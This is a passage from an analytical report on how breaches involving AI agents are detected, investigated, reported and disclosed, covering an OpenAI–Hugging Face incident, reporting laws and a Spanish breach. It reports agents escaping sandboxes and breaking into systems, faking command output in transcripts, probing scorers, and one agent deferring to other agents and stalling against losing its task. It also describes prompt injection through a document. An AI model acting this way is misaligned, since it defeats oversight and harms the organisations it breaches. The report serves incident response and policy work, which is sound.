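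| Amazon Q, July 2025 | AWS, after an outside report of a related flaw | About 5 days from the first code change | About 5 days, after a press report | Not shown | In part, from public archives | When the token was stolen and how far it reached |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | — | — | About 2 months, by the press | Not shown | No | What the role allowed and what Kiro was asked to do |
| Cline, early 2026 | A researcher, then StepSecurity | At most 12 days; 14 minutes for the release | Full account 7 days after the release | Yes, except for nightly extensions | Yes, against public records | Who took the token |
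| Meta's forum agent, reported March 2026 | — | Exposure lasted nearly 2 hours | —; the press reported it first | Not shown | No | What data staff saw |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Context.ai, then Vercel | — | 3 to 7 weeks after Context.ai found the intruder | Not shown | Only Vercel's npm packages | Number of customers, dates of the attack |
| OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | OpenAI | 1 day | 39 days | By OpenAI's account | Hardly | Why staff let the test continue |
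| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | About 2 days | 3 days; OpenAI's role after 8 | Largely | In part | What instructions the agents had |
| Anthropic's test agents, 2026 | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About 3 months | 6 days | In part | Not at publication | What happened on most of the 15 systems |
| Meta's and Google's test agents, 2026 | — | — | Google confirmed at least 3 months after the break-ins | — | — | Nearly everything |
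| AISI's test agents, July 2026 | AISI | Up to 3 days | — | By AISI's account | — | Full effect on the people targeted |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | A WorkOS employee | 5 days | 3 days | Yes | By a forensics firm | How the agent left the researcher's environment |

### Detection, repair and correction

A victim or an outsider noticed the breach first at Hugging Face and Cline. AWS found the malicious code only while following up a report from researchers, and Context.ai thought its incident was over until Vercel contacted it. These cases probably exaggerate how often companies miss their own breaches, because researchers and victims have more reason to publish than the companies do, and a company that catches an intruder within an hour and tells nobody won't appear in a table of known incidents.

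Fast detection also did little good when nobody acted on it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within a day of the June takeover, but the agents kept their access for another week. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access as early as late May, but OpenAI's own account is that one internal team noticed it. An anonymous employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* offers a possible reason why the news did not spread beyond that team: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." If staff regarded escapes as routine faults, they had little reason to tell anyone in charge.

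Cline, Salesloft, Context.ai and OpenAI all made a repair before they knew what the intruder or the agents could still reach. Jake Williams, an expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the first repair "nothing short of negligence". He relied on a timeline that doesn't record what the responders considered, so his verdict may be too harsh. A quick first repair is usually right, but calling it finished is an avoidable mistake, which Cline made when it told Khan that every old token had stopped working.

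Companies also reported finding no evidence of harm without saying where they had looked. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still assessing the effect on customers' data. Its later findings were narrower and more useful. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face reported no database writes from the machines it had examined, so readers could tell that the finding did not cover the others. Cline's assurance that nobody had accessed user data was weaker, because Cline had no records from its users' computers.

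Hugging Face dated its corrections too. On 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's creators had taken no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had put the exposed CyberGym application online. It also revised its description of five customer datasets to say that they only appeared to be connected to test solutions. OpenAI also dated its updates, but AWS didn't mark what it had changed in its Amazon Q bulletin. A customer who had read the first version and decided no action was needed would have had no reason to read it again.

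### What agents add to forensic work

Investigators of any break-in have to put events in order and work out what the intruder reached, but agents usually leave far more to read, and most of it records failed attempts. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, according to Fortune (2026). At one minute per action, one person would need about 290 hours to read them, or more than seven working weeks. The failures still matter because they show which defences held. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents did read one record that contained 136 keys.

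Investigators therefore use AI to read the logs, which adds a source of error. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood researchers had six days at OpenAI and judged a manual analysis "completely infeasible". In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. The agents' private code words also confused it. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were not confident they would have caught one. A person should at least check the original log entries behind every important finding.

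An agent's written reasoning gives investigators evidence that human intruders rarely leave. It helped the researchers correct OpenAI's first explanation of the attack. But the reasoning an agent writes may not describe what actually led to its actions, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends treating agents' accounts of themselves as leads, not proof. Investigators can check a lead by looking for actions that fit it. For example, if an agent writes that it wants to understand the scorer and then spends hours searching for records of scored runs, the explanation is probably right.

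Reports of altered transcripts can also overstate how much was changed. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7% of the transcripts examined were "spoofed", which suggests that entire transcripts were forged, but the agents had faked only the output of some commands in them.

It is particularly hard to tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed an outsider's instruction. Suppose an office agent reads 40 documents, one of which contains an instruction to email a contract to a stranger, and the agent then sends it. That looks like prompt injection, but the agent might have sent the contract anyway, perhaps because it misread the user's request.

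Investigators can test this by rebuilding the session and running it many times, with and without the suspicious document. If the agent sends the contract in 15 of 20 runs with the document and in none of 20 without it, the document almost certainly made the difference. If it sends the contract 15 times with the document and 14 times without it, the document probably had little effect. A single run of each proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

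This test requires the same model version, instructions and tool results, and the vendor may have replaced the model before anyone asks to run it. Containment can also make the test harder. OpenAI stopped using its research model on 25 July and moved the copies into restricted storage. That was sensible, but investigators can't replay an attack unless somebody can still run the model safely. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR also wants them to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which they can't learn from logs.

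At OpenAI, the instructions could also come from other agents. Mother Jones reports that one agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and tried to delay before going along with an experiment that would make it lose its own task. An investigator has to trace which agent posted the instruction and what that agent had read beforehand, because calling this either an outsider's attack or a wholly independent choice would be misleading.

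It may even be unclear who or what took an action. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, litigants and others to ask under whose authority a system acted. It advises companies to check whether their logs distinguish a person's actions from an agent's. It also recommends rehearsing an incident in which the company doesn't yet know that the activity began on its own systems. OpenAI was in that position when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe.

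### Who can require an explanation

Several laws require companies to report incidents. They differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it; affected people "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high | Data protection authority; affected people where the risk is high |
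| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (reporting since September 2026) | An actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
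| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | A safety incident at a large AI developer | 72 hours | The state |

None of these duties produces a public explanation with a cause, a timeline and evidence that outsiders can check. The GDPR comes closest for ordinary people, because a company must tell them about a breach that puts them at high risk. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to notify affected users and lets authorities inform the public when necessary. Notifications to authorities under both laws are normally confidential, as are reports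 to the AI Office. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans only anonymized annual summaries.

In the Amazon Q case, AWS distributed malicious code to customers in July 2025 and said nothing for days after withdrawing it. Under the current rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, that would very probably be a severe incident, since the definition includes malicious code in a product. AWS would then have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and inform the affected users.

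The AI laws fit the July attack on Hugging Face less well. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not escape, so the incident might qualify. But a company that reads the clause narrowly could decide that it doesn't, and the public might not find out.

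Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code of practice is clearer about computer attacks and gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act covers models on the EU market, so the research prototype behind most of the attack may fall outside it. OpenAI would have found it harder to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

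Deadlines also depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, responders investigated in June, and the company linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Counting from the moment an employee first saw something odd would make companies report many false alarms, while counting from when managers were certain would give slow investigators more time. Under European data protection authorities' guidance on the GDPR, a company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, and it must investigate early signs promptly.

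US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, quoted in The Indian Express, said that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary", and he wants Congress to make it mandatory. He is right about federal law, but California already requires companies to report the few incidents that meet its definition. A federal requirement to report incidents privately would help regulators count them, but other companies with the same faulty package server would benefit only if somebody published the cause.

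### The breach reported in Spain

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the first notification it had received of a breach apparently carried out with an AI agent. Its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes the attack in two sentences. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in, and then looked on its own for flaws in the application. This let it open invoices and change personal data.

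The agency cautions that all of this comes from the affected organisation's notification and still needs analysis. It adds that the attacker's use of a well-known model doesn't mean anyone compromised the model or its provider. On the published facts, an outsider used an agent as a tool, as CodeWall did against McKinsey, and the victim's own agent played no part.

Some press accounts were firmer than the AEPD, which wrote that an agent "habría" carried out the attack, a Spanish verb form that marks a claim as unconfirmed. Infobae's news agency report, *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), stated as fact that an agent had done it. Markovic's headline, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), leaves out that this was the first *notification* of such a breach. Other organisations may have had one earlier without recognising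 or reporting it. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* is more careful and notes that the AEPD named neither the organisation nor the model and did not say when its review would finish.

The most important missing detail is how the agent logged in. It could have used a stolen password, an unchanged default password, or an account it had opened itself, and each would call for a different precaution. The public also doesn't know how the organisation recognised that the activity came from an AI agent. Very fast requests would suggest automation, but ordinary attack scripts are also fast.

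The case would have been nearly invisible to outsiders if the AEPD hadn't written about it, because the agency publishes most notifications only as totals. It received 518 in June 2026 and 4,494 in the twelve months ending that June, according to AEPD (2026). Those totals count messages rather than separate breaches, and the June breakdown includes 185 amendments to earlier notifications. In the AEPD's December 2025 figures, 89 notifiers had informed the people affected, 85 intended to, and 45 said they wouldn't. Those 45 may have been within the law, because the duty to inform people applies only when the risk is high, but outsiders can't check that from a total.

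### How much to publish

Published details can help the next attacker. Khan's public test project may well have given the Cline intruder the method, but Cline removed the vulnerable workflows only after Khan published his article. The case therefore supports both keeping test material private while a flaw is open and publishing when the company doesn't respond.

Keeping a flaw secret protects others much less once it is repaired. An attacker can often work out what the repair changed by comparing the old and new versions of a program. This is harder with a service that runs only on the vendor's machines, but other services may contain a similar mistake. A vendor can usually describe the failed boundary without publishing a working attack. Cline could have explained its incident by saying that a workflow open to strangers shared a cache with one that held publishing tokens.

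Companies fear lawsuits because what they publish can become evidence against them, and California has already sued OpenAI. In the United States, companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly because this can keep the findings out of court. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were hired this way. Publishing can also bring criticism that a silent company avoids. Jessica Hebenstreit, another of the experts quoted by IANS, appreciated OpenAI's report but thought it "paints OpenAI in a worse light". A company comparing that reaction with the much thinner public record on Google's test agents might conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

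I still think the case for publication is stronger once the route is closed, mainly because OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts and discover its three incidents. The announcement did this even though it was short and partly wrong about the motive. A confidential report to a regulator would have done the same only if the regulator had warned Anthropic.

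Delayed release is the easiest compromise. Hugging Face published a short notice three days after shutting the agents out, a technical timeline eleven days later, and corrections three days after that. Affected companies should hear first, and exploit details can wait for a repair. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or a difficult repair could postpone publication indefinitely. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected to keep early notices honest. OpenAI could have used such labels to publish its first theory about the agents' motive as an assessment and revise it openly.

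When material can't be made public, a company can let independent reviewers see it and report their conclusions. The METR and Redwood researchers did this under OpenAI's terms, and they stated whether the redactions had removed anything important, which readers couldn't judge for themselves. Their statement applied only to the material they had seen. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, was quoted in The Indian Express as saying that the review covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging the repairs.

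A better arrangement would let reviewers choose the period they examine, include the company's response, and name any records they requested but did not receive. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. US law also reduces the fear of lawsuits in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, so its investigators can publish a probable cause without deciding who should pay. Legislators could give AI incident reviews similar protection, as long as courts could still obtain the underlying logs. Otherwise, a company could shield damaging evidence by handing it to a reviewer.
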